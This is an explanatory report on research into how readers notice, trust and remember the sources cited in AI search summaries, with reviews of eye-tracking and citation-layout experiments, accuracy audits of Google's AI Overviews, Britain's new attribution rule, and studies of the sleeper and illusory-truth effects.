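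On average, people looked at each results page for about 46 seconds. They spent 27 seconds on the summary and 15 on the ordinary results, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. The first result got 9% of the viewing time. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the first result got 31% of the time when it headed the page and 20% when a direct answer appeared above it. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different pages and participants, but it suggests that a summary draws attention away from the website just below it.

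Position on the page also mattered, since people looked at the 44% they could see without scrolling for four times as long as they looked at the rest.

The experiment can't show whether people look at the links inside a summary, because Allawati and colleagues removed them to suit the eye-tracking equipment. When the researchers asked whether the summary or the ordinary results seemed more trustworthy, four of the 33 people who answered objected that the summary didn't give its sources. The participants were young and highly educated (26 of the 36 had a master's degree or a doctorate), so other people might care less about missing links. *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results* (Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues, 2026) also used eye tracking to study Google's AI Overviews, but it examined trust, not memory.

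For Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google's AI Overviews*, three analysts went frame by frame through screen recordings of about 400 encounters with AI Overviews. In half of the encounters, people scrolled through no more than about 30% of the summary, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. In November 2026, only about half of Google's summaries had an inline link in the top third of the text. If people still scroll as they did in the recordings, they would stop before reaching any inline link in roughly a quarter of encounters, though they might still see cards or icons elsewhere on the page.

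### Hovering without opening

*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared ways of displaying the same sources. The study asked 394 Americans to use a chatbot with web search to prepare a short essay on a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Participants had to send the chatbot at least four messages and write at least 50 words.

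The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five layouts. One showed no sources. The other four placed small markers in the text and used the same source cards, each with a page's title, its website's name and icon, and a snippet. The layouts differed in where the cards appeared:

- In the collapsible list, the cards stayed hidden until people clicked a button.
- In the hover-card layout, a card popped up when people moved the cursor over a marker.
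- The footer list showed all the cards below each answer.
- The sidebar kept the cards beside the text, lined up with the sentences they supported.

People hovered over cards 26.7 times on average with the footer and 24.0 times with the sidebar, compared with 5.2 times with hover cards and 3.8 times with the collapsible list. They rarely opened a source in any layout, with average clicks per person ranging from 0.32 with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list, which had the fewest hovers.

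Some of the extra hovering was probably accidental, which would help explain why it didn't lead to more opening. Unlike a hidden card, a card that is always on the screen is in the cursor's way, so someone scrolling past the footer may trigger several hovers without reading it.

A preview can also make visiting the source unnecessary. He and Liu suggest that people clicked least with hover cards because they had already learned what they wanted to know from the card. If our reader with the bleeding gums only wants to know who published the tip, a hover card with the pharmacy's name is enough. With the collapsible list, she would have to click a marker or open the list to find out. People who do that are probably also more interested in the sources to begin with.

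The task gave people little reason to read further, since a 50-word essay doesn't require much evidence. He and Liu also report no test of whether the differences in clicks could be due to chance.

### Why the sidebar may have changed people's minds

He and Liu asked people how much they agreed with the proposal before and after the task. Of the four layouts with sources, only the sidebar reliably increased agreement compared with the layout without sources. He and Liu suggest that constantly displaying a source beside a claim makes the claim more persuasive. Readers might take the card as a sign that the claim is supported, without checking the page. The footer list showed the same cards and attracted as much hovering, but it had no reliable effect on agreement. If the sidebar's effect is real, it probably comes from having each card next to its claim.

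The size of the effect is hard to judge. He and Liu estimated that the odds of a larger shift toward agreement were about 6.6 times as high with the sidebar (1.89 on a logarithmic scale). But their statistical model let the effect vary with the number of citations, so this figure describes someone whose chatbot had cited nothing. The estimated effect shrank by 0.06 on the logarithmic scale with each citation. People in their later experiment, which used the same underlying AI model, saw about 26 citations each. With that many, the effect would be about 0.33, or odds only 1.4 times as high. He and Liu could not reliably distinguish the shrinkage from zero, so the true effect could be larger or smaller than that.

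They also do not report whether the chatbot's answers leaned toward one side. If the sidebar made the answers more persuasive, people should have moved toward whichever side the answers favored. Checking this would require comparing the changes in people's views with the answers.

### When people have to cite sources

In the next experiment in *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) gave people a reason to use the sources by requiring each essay to cite at least four different ones. They recruited 372 Americans, dropped the layout without sources, and kept the other four layouts and the essay questions. Before starting, everyone had to watch a video showing how to find and check sources in their layout.

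The table gives the averages per person. He and Liu counted hovers over the markers in the text separately from hovers over the cards.

| Layout | Hovers over cards | Hovers over markers | Sources opened | Total time reading them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover cards | 6.2 | 16.6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer list | 26.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
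| Sidebar | 33.1 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

In the 2025 experiment, people with the sidebar hovered over cards about six times as often as people with the collapsible list, but only about 1.7 times as often when hovers over markers were also counted. Part of the sidebar's apparent advantage may therefore have come from where people could point the cursor.

As before, people opened the most sources with the collapsible list and the fewest with hover cards. This makes it more likely that previews replace visits, especially since people hovered over the markers about equally often in both layouts.

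Even people who had to cite sources mostly did so without opening them. The average essay contained more than five citations to at least four different sources, but people with hover cards opened only 1.2 sources on average, so they cited an average of at least 2.8 sources they had never opened.

In every layout, people who opened a source spent an average of only 15 to 20 seconds per visit (total reading time divided by the number of openings). He and Liu report shorter average visits for hover cards than for the footer list (7.0 seconds compared with 11.7), but their averages probably count people who opened nothing as zero.

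They also had a language model, GPT-5.1, score the essays for critical thinking, including how well people combined sources and weighed evidence. As the chatbot gave more citations, scores stayed flat or fell with most layouts but rose with the sidebar. He and Liu think the sidebar worked as an external memory, so people didn't have to keep track of the sources themselves. People using it also returned to the sources more often while writing. Their next recorded action after writing was to look over the sources 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list.

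The sidebar's advantage over the collapsible list depended on having many citations. In the statistical model, the sidebar's overall score is 0.36 points lower than the list's for someone with no citations, and each citation narrows that gap by about 0.02. The two layouts would therefore score the same at about 18 citations, and the sidebar would be only slightly ahead at the average of 26. An AI Overview typically has eight or nine links, so these results give little reason to expect that a sidebar beside a single summary would lead to better thinking.

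He and Liu also did not assign the number of citations at random. People who asked the chatbot more questions generally saw more citations, and they may have been more engaged for other reasons. An experiment that fixed the number of citations in advance could separate the effect of citations from the effect of engagement.

### Checking an answer without checking its sources

Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates in Hong Kong to use nine chat assistants and judge how accurate the answers were. The students answered questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. The researchers didn't mention the references, so that any use of them would be the students' own choice.

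Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. The students were still satisfied with most answers, giving average ratings above 4 out of 5 for most assistants, including some with poorer references.

This result is preliminary, because 12 students from one university are too small and narrow a sample to generalize from. The assistants also differed in both their answers and the number of references they gave, so it is unclear which part of a design led to more hovering. The study's most useful finding is that the students seldom opened references even though their task was to judge accuracy. They seem to have relied on whether an answer sounded right, which would be sensible for questions they already knew something about.

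### From looking to remembering

Neither He and Liu nor Ouyang and Narechania tested what people remembered about the sources. Seeing a source may not be enough to remember it. In an experiment by Metzger and colleagues, people saw a website with every statement and remembered almost none of the sites.

People who read more of a page seem to remember its publisher better. British news readers who read only a few lines named the outlet less often than those who read more. But the people who read more may already have been more interested in the story or more familiar with the outlet. Visits of 15 to 20 seconds, like those in He and Liu's experiment, are probably closer to reading a few lines.

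No one has measured how well people remember a source they have only previewed, and this could determine which layout is best for memory. Suppose people remember the publisher of one in three pages they open and one in ten they preview, and that each hover reveals a different source. Based on He and Liu's averages, someone with hover cards might open 1.2 pages and preview 15 others, and so remember about 1.9 publishers. Someone with the collapsible list might open 4.5 and preview 5, and so remember 2.0, which is about the same. If people remembered one in five of the publishers they previewed, they would remember 3.4 in total with hover cards and 2.5 with the list. If they remembered one in twenty, they would remember about 1.2 with hover cards and 1.8 with the list.

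He and Liu could have tested this at little cost by asking participants a few days later which websites their essays had cited.

### Proposed designs and official rules

Many other designs have not been tested in experiments yet. He and Liu propose an interface that shows hover cards while people draft and a sidebar when they review their work. Ouyang and Narechania suggest studying warning labels on doubtful sources and interactive displays of where information came from. Zindulka and colleagues recommend visible cues that help people remember which parts of a piece of work came from AI, though not which page an answer cites.

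In September 2025, Google tested moving the source cards on computers from beside the summary to below it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests AI Overviews With Citation Cards At Bottom* (2025) guessed that very few people would click them there. A 2026 experiment by He and Liu only weakly supports that guess: people opened 2.2 sources when the list was in the footer and 2.6 when it was in the sidebar. But the participants had to cite sources, which gave them a reason to scroll down that most people searching Google don't have.

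In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google until December 3 to comply with a new legal duty to display sources clearly. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and to give users a clear way to reach the original content. The CMA explains in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that users should be able to test whether the content is true and that publishers should be able to protect the value of their brands.

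The rule sets no size, position or number for the links, and it lets Google consider "design aesthetics", the user's experience and the variety of sources. Google opposed "excessive attribution" but said it would comply, according to *Google ordered to put clearer links in AI search*.

Google must also explain how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions, and tell publishers how often their links appear in its AI features and how often people click them. The CMA's summary for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), says these figures will combine features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers therefore won't be able to use them to tell which feature brought a visitor. If a new layout made more people notice and remember a publisher's name without clicking, the click figures wouldn't show it.

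## Does trust in a summary match how reliable it is?

Clearer links should make a summary's claims easier to check, but they may also lead readers to believe claims without checking them. In experiments from 2024, people trusted AI answers slightly more when the answers had links, and didn't seem to notice when a link was broken or irrelevant. Whether that extra trust is justified depends on how often the answers are right and whether people can tell which ones are wrong.

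### Matching the average is not enough

Suppose three readers see the same 100 claims in AI summaries, and 88 of the claims are right. Ines accepts all 100. Omar has heard that summaries are wrong 12% of the time, so he accepts 88 claims at random. Ruth also accepts 88, but she knows the subjects well enough that eight of the 12 claims she rejects are wrong.

| | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Right claims rejected | Total mistakes |
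|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 88 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Omar (on average) | 77.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 21.1 |
| Ruth | 84 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Omar's overall level of trust matches the summaries' reliability exactly, while Ines trusts them too much. But Omar accepts 88% of both the right claims and the wrong ones, so he doesn't tell them apart, and he makes nearly twice as many mistakes as Ines. Ruth accepts as many claims as Omar, but she accepts 95% of the right ones and only 33% of the wrong ones.

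Omar can't tell the right claims from the wrong ones, so if accepting one is worth the risk, accepting all of them is. With 88 right claims for every 12 wrong ones, he should accept everything if believing a wrong claim is less than about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. Otherwise he should accept nothing without checking. Ines's policy therefore makes sense for sports trivia but not for drug doses.

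Omar would do better to be 88% confident in every claim, because he would then know to check before doing anything risky.

### Accuracy and support are different measures

Auditors check whether the claims in AI summaries are right and whether the cited pages support them. A summary can pass only one of these checks if it accurately repeats a page's mistake or makes a true claim that the page doesn't mention.

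At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi checked whether Google's AI Overviews were accurate and whether the linked pages supported them. About nine in ten answers were right, according to *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), the newspaper's article as carried by The Star. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved between Google's Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 models, but the share of right answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. For Gemini 3, these figures imply that of 100 answers, about 40 were right and fully supported, 50 were right without full support, and 10 were wrong.

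Xu and colleagues measured only whether the cited pages supported the claims, and their result looks much better. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% agreed with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not address 7.0%. For example, one summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, when a cited page described only a flight around it. The 7.0% may be too high, because the researchers did not read cited pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which may have supported some of those claims.

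Much of the gap between Xu and colleagues' 89% and Oumi's 44% comes from what each study counted. Xu and colleagues scored single claims, while Oumi checked whether the links completely supported an answer. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, an answer with seven claims would be fully supported only 44% of the time. The summaries that Xu and colleagues collected averaged 13 claims each.

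Summaries seem less reliable for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading rules written by physicians, in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

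These questions were long, with a median of 31 words, whereas Xu and colleagues used trending searches, about half of them on sports. They also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it, even if the link was beside a different sentence. Both teams used AI models to check the text against the cited pages. The model Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements and was usually stricter when they disagreed. The 56.7% figure is corrected for this.

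Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy by having another model, GPT-4.1, grade each summary by the physicians' rules. A rule might give seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or subtract eight for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. A summary can also lose accuracy points by leaving out something true, so the first figure doesn't mean that 46% of the claims were false. A more direct sign of danger is that, on questions for which the physicians had listed a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, the summaries made such a claim 22.2% of the time.

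| Audit | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, in The Star | Answers that were right | About 90% |
| Oumi, in The Decoder | Right answers that the links fully supported | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims that agreed with the cited pages | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited health statements that the pages supported | 57% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Physicians' points earned for accuracy | 54% |

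Agnoli and colleagues also found that summaries whose statements had more support did not score higher for accuracy. Errors by the two grading models would partly hide any real connection, so a weak one may still exist. But a reader who found that the links matched the summary would have learned little about whether a doctor would approve of it.

A summary can cite a respectable website and still misreport it. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely unrelated to whether the pages supported the claims. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and a detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such pages could be accurate, but they are weaker confirmation of an AI summary than they appear.

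Liu, Zhang and Liang published a similar audit in 2023, but the systems they tested are now mainly of historical interest. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists assessed news answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages, concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresent the news. Readers therefore can't match their trust to a single percentage. Nine in ten is a reasonable starting point for a factual question, but the starting point for a complicated health question should be much lower.

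### The same answer with and without an AI label

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on trust in AI summaries. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They had collected the answers from the trial version of Google's AI Overviews. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale. The average of these five ratings was the measure of trust. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with a friend.

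The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain AI answer without links and knew that an AI had produced it. The table shows how the other groups' average ratings differed from that group's.

| What people saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text in an answer box, with a note that no AI had produced it | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| The AI answer with links to references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
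| The AI answer after an explanation of how the feature works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| The AI answer with colors marking well-supported and doubtful statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| The AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the evidence for this is weak. The main analysis treated the 44,343 ratings as independent, but each person gave nine, and a generally trusting person tends to rate all nine highly. The researchers therefore ran a second test that shuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. In 27% of the shuffles, the gap in trust was as large as the real one, compared with 2.4% for the gap in willingness to share. So people may be more reluctant to share an AI answer than to believe it, though the groups' pages differed in design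 as well as in label.

The effect of links passed the same test, with an effect as large appearing in 3% of the shuffles. But it was small. Links raised trust by less than a tenth of the typical variation in individual ratings, which was about 1.2 points even after accounting for people's backgrounds and the topic.

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology. Without links, these groups trusted AI answers less than college graduates and technology workers did. Links also raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans, who trusted AI answers without links the most. The effect of links varied little with how often people already used AI, though frequent users trusted AI answers more in general.

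### Bad links and random links

Li and Aral also put one bad link in each of seven answers shown to people whose answers included links. Five of these links were broken, and the other two led to irrelevant pages. People trusted an answer with a bad link 0.02 points less than one without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People spent the most time on the page for their first answer, but even those who got a bad link there did not trust that answer noticeably less.

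The researchers swapped only one link per answer, so the result shows that people overlook a single bad link. It doesn't show that fake references work as well as real ones, although it is often taken to mean that. The margin of error also allows for a loss of up to about 0.05 points from the swap, roughly half of what links had added.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, went further and made all of the citations random for some participants. In March 2024, they invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were the top Google results for the answer's text. For others, they were pages the software had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number,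 and people had to move the cursor over it to see the web address.

Trust in answers without citations averaged 7.7 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for answers with one citation and 8.2 for answers with five. Going from one citation to five made no reliable difference. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. But the increase for random citations, 0.13, is only about 1.2 times its standard error, by a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, so it could easily be due to chance. They also found that valid citations earned more trust than random ones, which is puzzling because the two looked identical until someone moved the cursor over them, and people did that for only 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking would have had to lower trust by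 nearly three points to explain the whole gap. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, which is probably less than one point below the average for valid citations. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to differences between the two groups of people or their questions.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them. This is a correlation, so doubt may have led people to check, or checking may have led them to doubt. Doubt probably came first in many cases, since people with valid citations had less reason to lose trust after checking. People who checked a random citation rated that answer about the same as people rated answers without citations, but they didn't become more suspicious of the chatbot's later answers. So checking seems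 to have removed the trust the citation had added without teaching people anything about the system.

### Trust and accuracy on the same claims

Measuring discrimination requires comparing people's trust in right answers with their trust in wrong ones, and none of these results does that. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, made this comparison for answer boxes. They asked 96 people in Britain four medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag, before and after showing them a page of search results. The page had ten ordinary results, or nine and an answer box. The box's answer was right or wrong according to a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the medical evidence), or it contradicted the person's first answer.

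People rated the credibility of the boxes at 7.8 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary result in the same place. They rated wrong boxes at 8.5 and right ones at 6.8. The share of people with the right answer fell from 62.5% to 32.3% after they saw a wrong box, and rose from 60.4% to 75.0% after they saw a right one.

The published tests overstate how certain these changes are, because they appear to count each person's answer ten times, once for every result on the page. If each person is counted once, the figures imply that about 33 of the 96 people switched from the right answer to the wrong one after seeing a box with a wrong answer, and about four switched the other way. A difference that large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

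People's confidence in their answers also rose to the same level whether the box was right or wrong, from about 3.5 to 4.9 out of 7 after a right box and from 3.4 to 4.9 after a wrong one. After seeing a wrong box, 80% of people who had been unsure at first ended up with the wrong answer, compared with 44% of those who had been confident.

Wrong boxes may have seemed more credible than right ones only because of the texts used in this experiment. There were only eight, one right and one wrong for each question, and the wrong ones may have been better written or more definite. People also couldn't open any of the pages. The safer conclusion is that people could not tell a wrong box from a right one on subjects they knew little about. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports that people without strong views also tended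 to adopt the position in the answer box on questions with no correct answer, such as whether students should wear uniforms.

Li and Aral did not compare trust in correct and incorrect AI summaries. Two of their nine answers contained mistakes, which would be too few for a firm conclusion anyway. The answer on government policies to fight inflation included tax cuts and higher spending, which are remedies for deflation, and the one on adult vaccines gave the wrong age range for a booster. The results by topic are still suggestive, because links reliably raised trust on only three of the nine topics and inflation was one of them, although its answer was partly wrong and cited an article about fighting deflation.

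### Why links persuade people who don't open them

People seem slightly wary of an answer when they know an AI wrote it, yet they trust it more when it has links, which they seldom open. In Li and Aral's experiment, links made up for the trust lost to the AI label. An AI answer with links scored about 0.05 points higher on trust than the same text in an answer box that people believed didn't use AI, though a difference that small could be chance.

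Trusting unopened links can be reasonable. In a scientific journal or a courtroom, someone may well check the references and expose a false one, so readers who never look up a footnote can benefit from those who do. An AI summary gives them less of this protection because few people open the cited pages, and Google may write a different text for the next person, so a mistake that one reader catches may not be corrected for anyone else.

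Links would also have to appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones to help readers tell them apart, and there is little sign that they do. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between support and accuracy, and most of the right answers in Oumi's analysis lacked full support. A complete absence of links may be a more useful warning. In the health audit, 17.6% of summaries for the riskiest questions had no links, compared with 6.4% for the least risky. Missing links are therefore a sign that a question is one to take to a doctor, although they don't show that the summary is wrong.

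Li and Aral call the effect of links a "veneer of rigor" and regard it as a danger. It is harder to establish whether links make people trust summaries too much on average, because a trust rating of five out of seven can't be compared with an accuracy of 90%. Surveys have the same problem. *What the public wants*, an article for journalists, reports that 64% of people in Britain come across AI-generated answers and 40% trust them, but this doesn't measure what share of the claims people believe. If a typical reader thought that summaries were right 70% of the time, and links raised that to 75%, her trust would be closer to Oumi's figure. For the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues studied, the same increase might take her further from the truth.

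To test calibration, researchers would have to ask people how likely each claim is to be true and compare their answers with the facts. They would also need new data. Li and Aral finished collecting theirs by early April 2024, as did Ding and colleagues. Google had not yet launched AI Overviews to the public, and people's trust may have changed after two years of seeing summaries every day.

### Who gets the blame for a mistake

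When an AI summary gets something wrong, some people blame the publisher named beside it. The BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* reports an Ipsos poll of British adults in which 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. In answer to a separate question, 23% wanted news providers to take responsibility for content that carried their name, even if the AI had introduced the error. People also blame the AI companies, according to the report.

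The BBC has an interest in the result because these assistants summarize its news. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* reports on the BBC's case that AI answers harm the news industry. A survey can show whom people hold responsible in principle, but not how much trust a newspaper loses after a real mistake. An experiment could test this by showing people the same wrong summary with and without the newspaper's name, then asking how much they trust the newspaper.

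In 7,491 summaries, Xu and colleagues found 2,609 claims that a cited page contradicted, or about one for every three summaries. This matters to publishers because a reader who didn't open the page might assume that the claim, and any error in it, came from the publisher.

Readers can credit or blame a publisher only if they notice its name. If most people ignore the links, publishers get little credit for good information and little blame for bad summaries. Britain's regulator now requires clearer attribution, which could increase both, so publishers will benefit most if the summaries report their work correctly.

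## What happens to a belief once its source is forgotten?

Suppose our reader with the bleeding gums notices that the green tea tip comes from a pharmacy chain, suspects that it wants to sell her something, and decides to only half believe the tip. A month later, she will still half believe it only if she remembers either the chain or her own doubt. If she remembers only that green tea helps bleeding gums, she will have lost her reason to doubt it.

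During the Second World War, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield measured the opinions of US soldiers either five days or nine weeks after an army propaganda film was shown. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. They called this the sleeper effect. One of their explanations was that soldiers distrusted the film at first, then remembered its message but forgot its source.

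### The same article from Oppenheimer or Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested that explanation on Yale students. Each student read four short articles, with the source named at the end. Some saw an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class trusted. Others saw the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% trusted.

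The main analysis covers 61 students and 244 readings, half with a trusted source. Right after reading, a net 23.0% of opinions had moved toward the article when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it wasn't. Four weeks later, the net share had fallen by 10.7 points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 for distrusted ones, which left the two about level. Students learned about as much from either kind of source. They got 84% of quiz questions right just after reading trusted sources and 82% after distrusted ones, and about two-thirds right in both cases a month later.

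But after four weeks, between 55% and 77% of the students, depending on the group, could still name the source when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the source no longer came to mind when students thought about the topic, a separation psychologists call dissociation. In a 1953 experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, reminding people of the source brought its influence back.

So our reader might be able to name the pharmacy chain if asked, yet never think of it while recommending green tea to a friend. People are seldom asked for a source in conversation, so those who pass a test of source memory may still have lost the benefit of knowing the source.

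### Was the effect real?

The 7.4-point gain amounts to nine opinions out of 122. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, pointed out that no laboratory study had found a statistically reliable rise in agreement with a distrusted source. Researchers had instead compared two trends, one falling and one roughly flat, and called the difference a sleeper effect.

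Gillig and Greenwald tested seven times for a sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. They used messages on penicillin, medical checkups and vitamin C with 656 people. Agreement with messages from distrusted sources stayed flat over about two weeks, although the experiments were large enough to detect a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell, unless people had read counterarguments beforehand. The researchers suggested that this fall alone could explain earlier reports of the effect, and said they did not know under what conditions, if any, it occurs.

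Their vitamin C message also shows why the design needs a group that never sees the message. People who saw it at first agreed with it less than people who hadn't, but their agreement later recovered. Without the comparison group, that recovery would look like delayed persuasion. A sound test also needs a message that persuades people on its own and a reason for doubt strong enough to cancel that effect at first. If people accept the message despite the doubt, their agreement has little room to rise later.

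*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. The table shows the average change in agreement from the first test to the delayed one, in standard deviations.

| What people received | Change over time |
|---|---|
| A message from a trusted source | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| A distrusted source as the reason for doubt | +0.02 |
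| A disclaimer as the reason for doubt | +0.22 |
| The reason for doubt after the message, with readers able and motivated to think about it | About +0.25 |

On average, people's agreement with messages they had reason to doubt rose no more over time than opinions drifted among people who saw no message. Gillig and Greenwald were right about the typical experiment. A larger rise, known as the sleeper effect, appeared under narrower conditions, when people took in the arguments first and only then learned why they should doubt them. Greenwald helped find these conditions in 17 experiments that he published with Anthony Pratkanis and others in 1988.

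Gillig and Greenwald may have failed to find a sleeper effect because people were given the reason for doubt before the message. Kumkale and Albarracín list the data they used from that study among experiments with this order. They also found that the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people could recall the reason for doubt, though only 11 data sets included recall rates.

The difference between disclaimers and distrusted sources matters most for AI summaries. Readers who see a disclaimer learn that the message is false, while those who see a doubtful source only have reason to suspect it. Even when readers learned of the distrusted source after the message, agreement rose by just 0.09, and the margin of error included zero. Many of the experiments were small, with a median of 27 people given a reason for doubt. A pharmacy is a doubtful source, so our reader's belief will most likely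 stay about the same.

### Labels on advertisements

*Source memory for advertisements* measured belief and source memory in the same people. In the first experiment, 122 German students rated 80 statements about invented brands from −3 (not credible) to +3 (highly credible). A label marked each statement as an advertisement or as a press release from an independent product-testing foundation. After ten minutes of memorizing digits, the students rated the statements again without labels and took a surprise test on where each had come from. The second experiment, with 111 students, added statements that had no label.

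The table shows ratings for the more believable statements, such as a claim that certain glucose tablets had done well in a standardized test.

| Label | At first reading | About ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: advertisement | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Experiment 1: testing foundation | 1.37 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2: advertisement | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Experiment 2: no label | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Experiment 2: testing foundation | 1.20 | 0.72 |

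The gap between the two labels shrank from 0.71 to 0.27 in the first experiment and from 0.49 to 0.09 in the second, because statements from the foundation lost credibility while the advertisements gained none. Gillig and Greenwald described the same pattern over weeks, but here it appeared within minutes.

Students rated statements labeled as advertisements as less credible than those attributed to the foundation. But across all statements in the second experiment, they rated advertisements no lower than unlabeled statements, perhaps because they were already suspicious of product claims without a source. The label therefore created hardly any doubt that could fade once students forgot it.

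The probability that students remembered the source of a statement they recognized, estimated with a processing tree model, ranged from .02 to .37 in the first experiment. In the second, it ranged from .00 for implausible statements without a label to .24 for believable statements from the foundation. Students in that experiment remembered the advertisement label for only 8% of the statements they recognized. They had rated every statement with the label in view, so inattention is a less likely explanation than it is for people who skim a summary.

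When students had forgotten the label, they guessed from the content, and they were more likely to attribute implausible statements to advertising. The software had paired labels with statements at random, so guessing this way could not make them more accurate. Outside the laboratory it often would, since advertisements make more inflated claims than testing institutes do.

Inferring a forgotten source from how believable a claim seems does the most harm when the claim is false but sounds reasonable. In a 2004 study, Alison Fragale and Chip Heath showed people urban myths about contaminated food. People who had seen a myth more often were more likely to credit it to Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products, than to the National Enquirer, a tabloid. Their belief seems to have shaped their memory of the source. If a reader finds an AI-summarized claim about green tea plausible, she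 may later "remember" that it came from a health service, and then treat that source as a reason to believe the claim, even though she inferred the source from her own first impression.

### Claims that people meet more than once

People also tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Repetition adds no evidence, but it makes a statement feel familiar and easy to process. In an experiment in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether the statements had first been labeled "advertising" or "scientific study". The labels had no significant effect on later ratings. As the title indicates, the effect can disappear when people focus on accuracy.

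*The Trajectory of Truth* describes how forgetting the source could make the truth effect grow over time, if people forget that they saw a statement earlier in the experiment and attribute its familiarity to some better source. Explanations based on familiarity or ease of processing predict that the effect will shrink, because both fade. The study followed the same people for up to a month and found that the truth effect got smaller as the delay grew. Forgetting the source is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the effect, though it could still play a part.

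There is less evidence on delays of more than a week. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* sorts 361 measurements by the time between reading and testing, and only 41 fall in that range.

AI summaries give people new ways to see the same claim twice. Our reader might see the green tea tip in Google's summary, then in a chatbot's answer, and feel more confident in it because two sources agree, even though both may have taken it from the pharmacy's article.

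### Do warnings last?

Warnings resemble disclaimers, which produced the larger sleeper effects, so they are the most likely to wear off. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news help briefly and that bias returns with time. It attributes this to dissociation, meaning that a reader who later sees the story without its warning may no longer connect the two.

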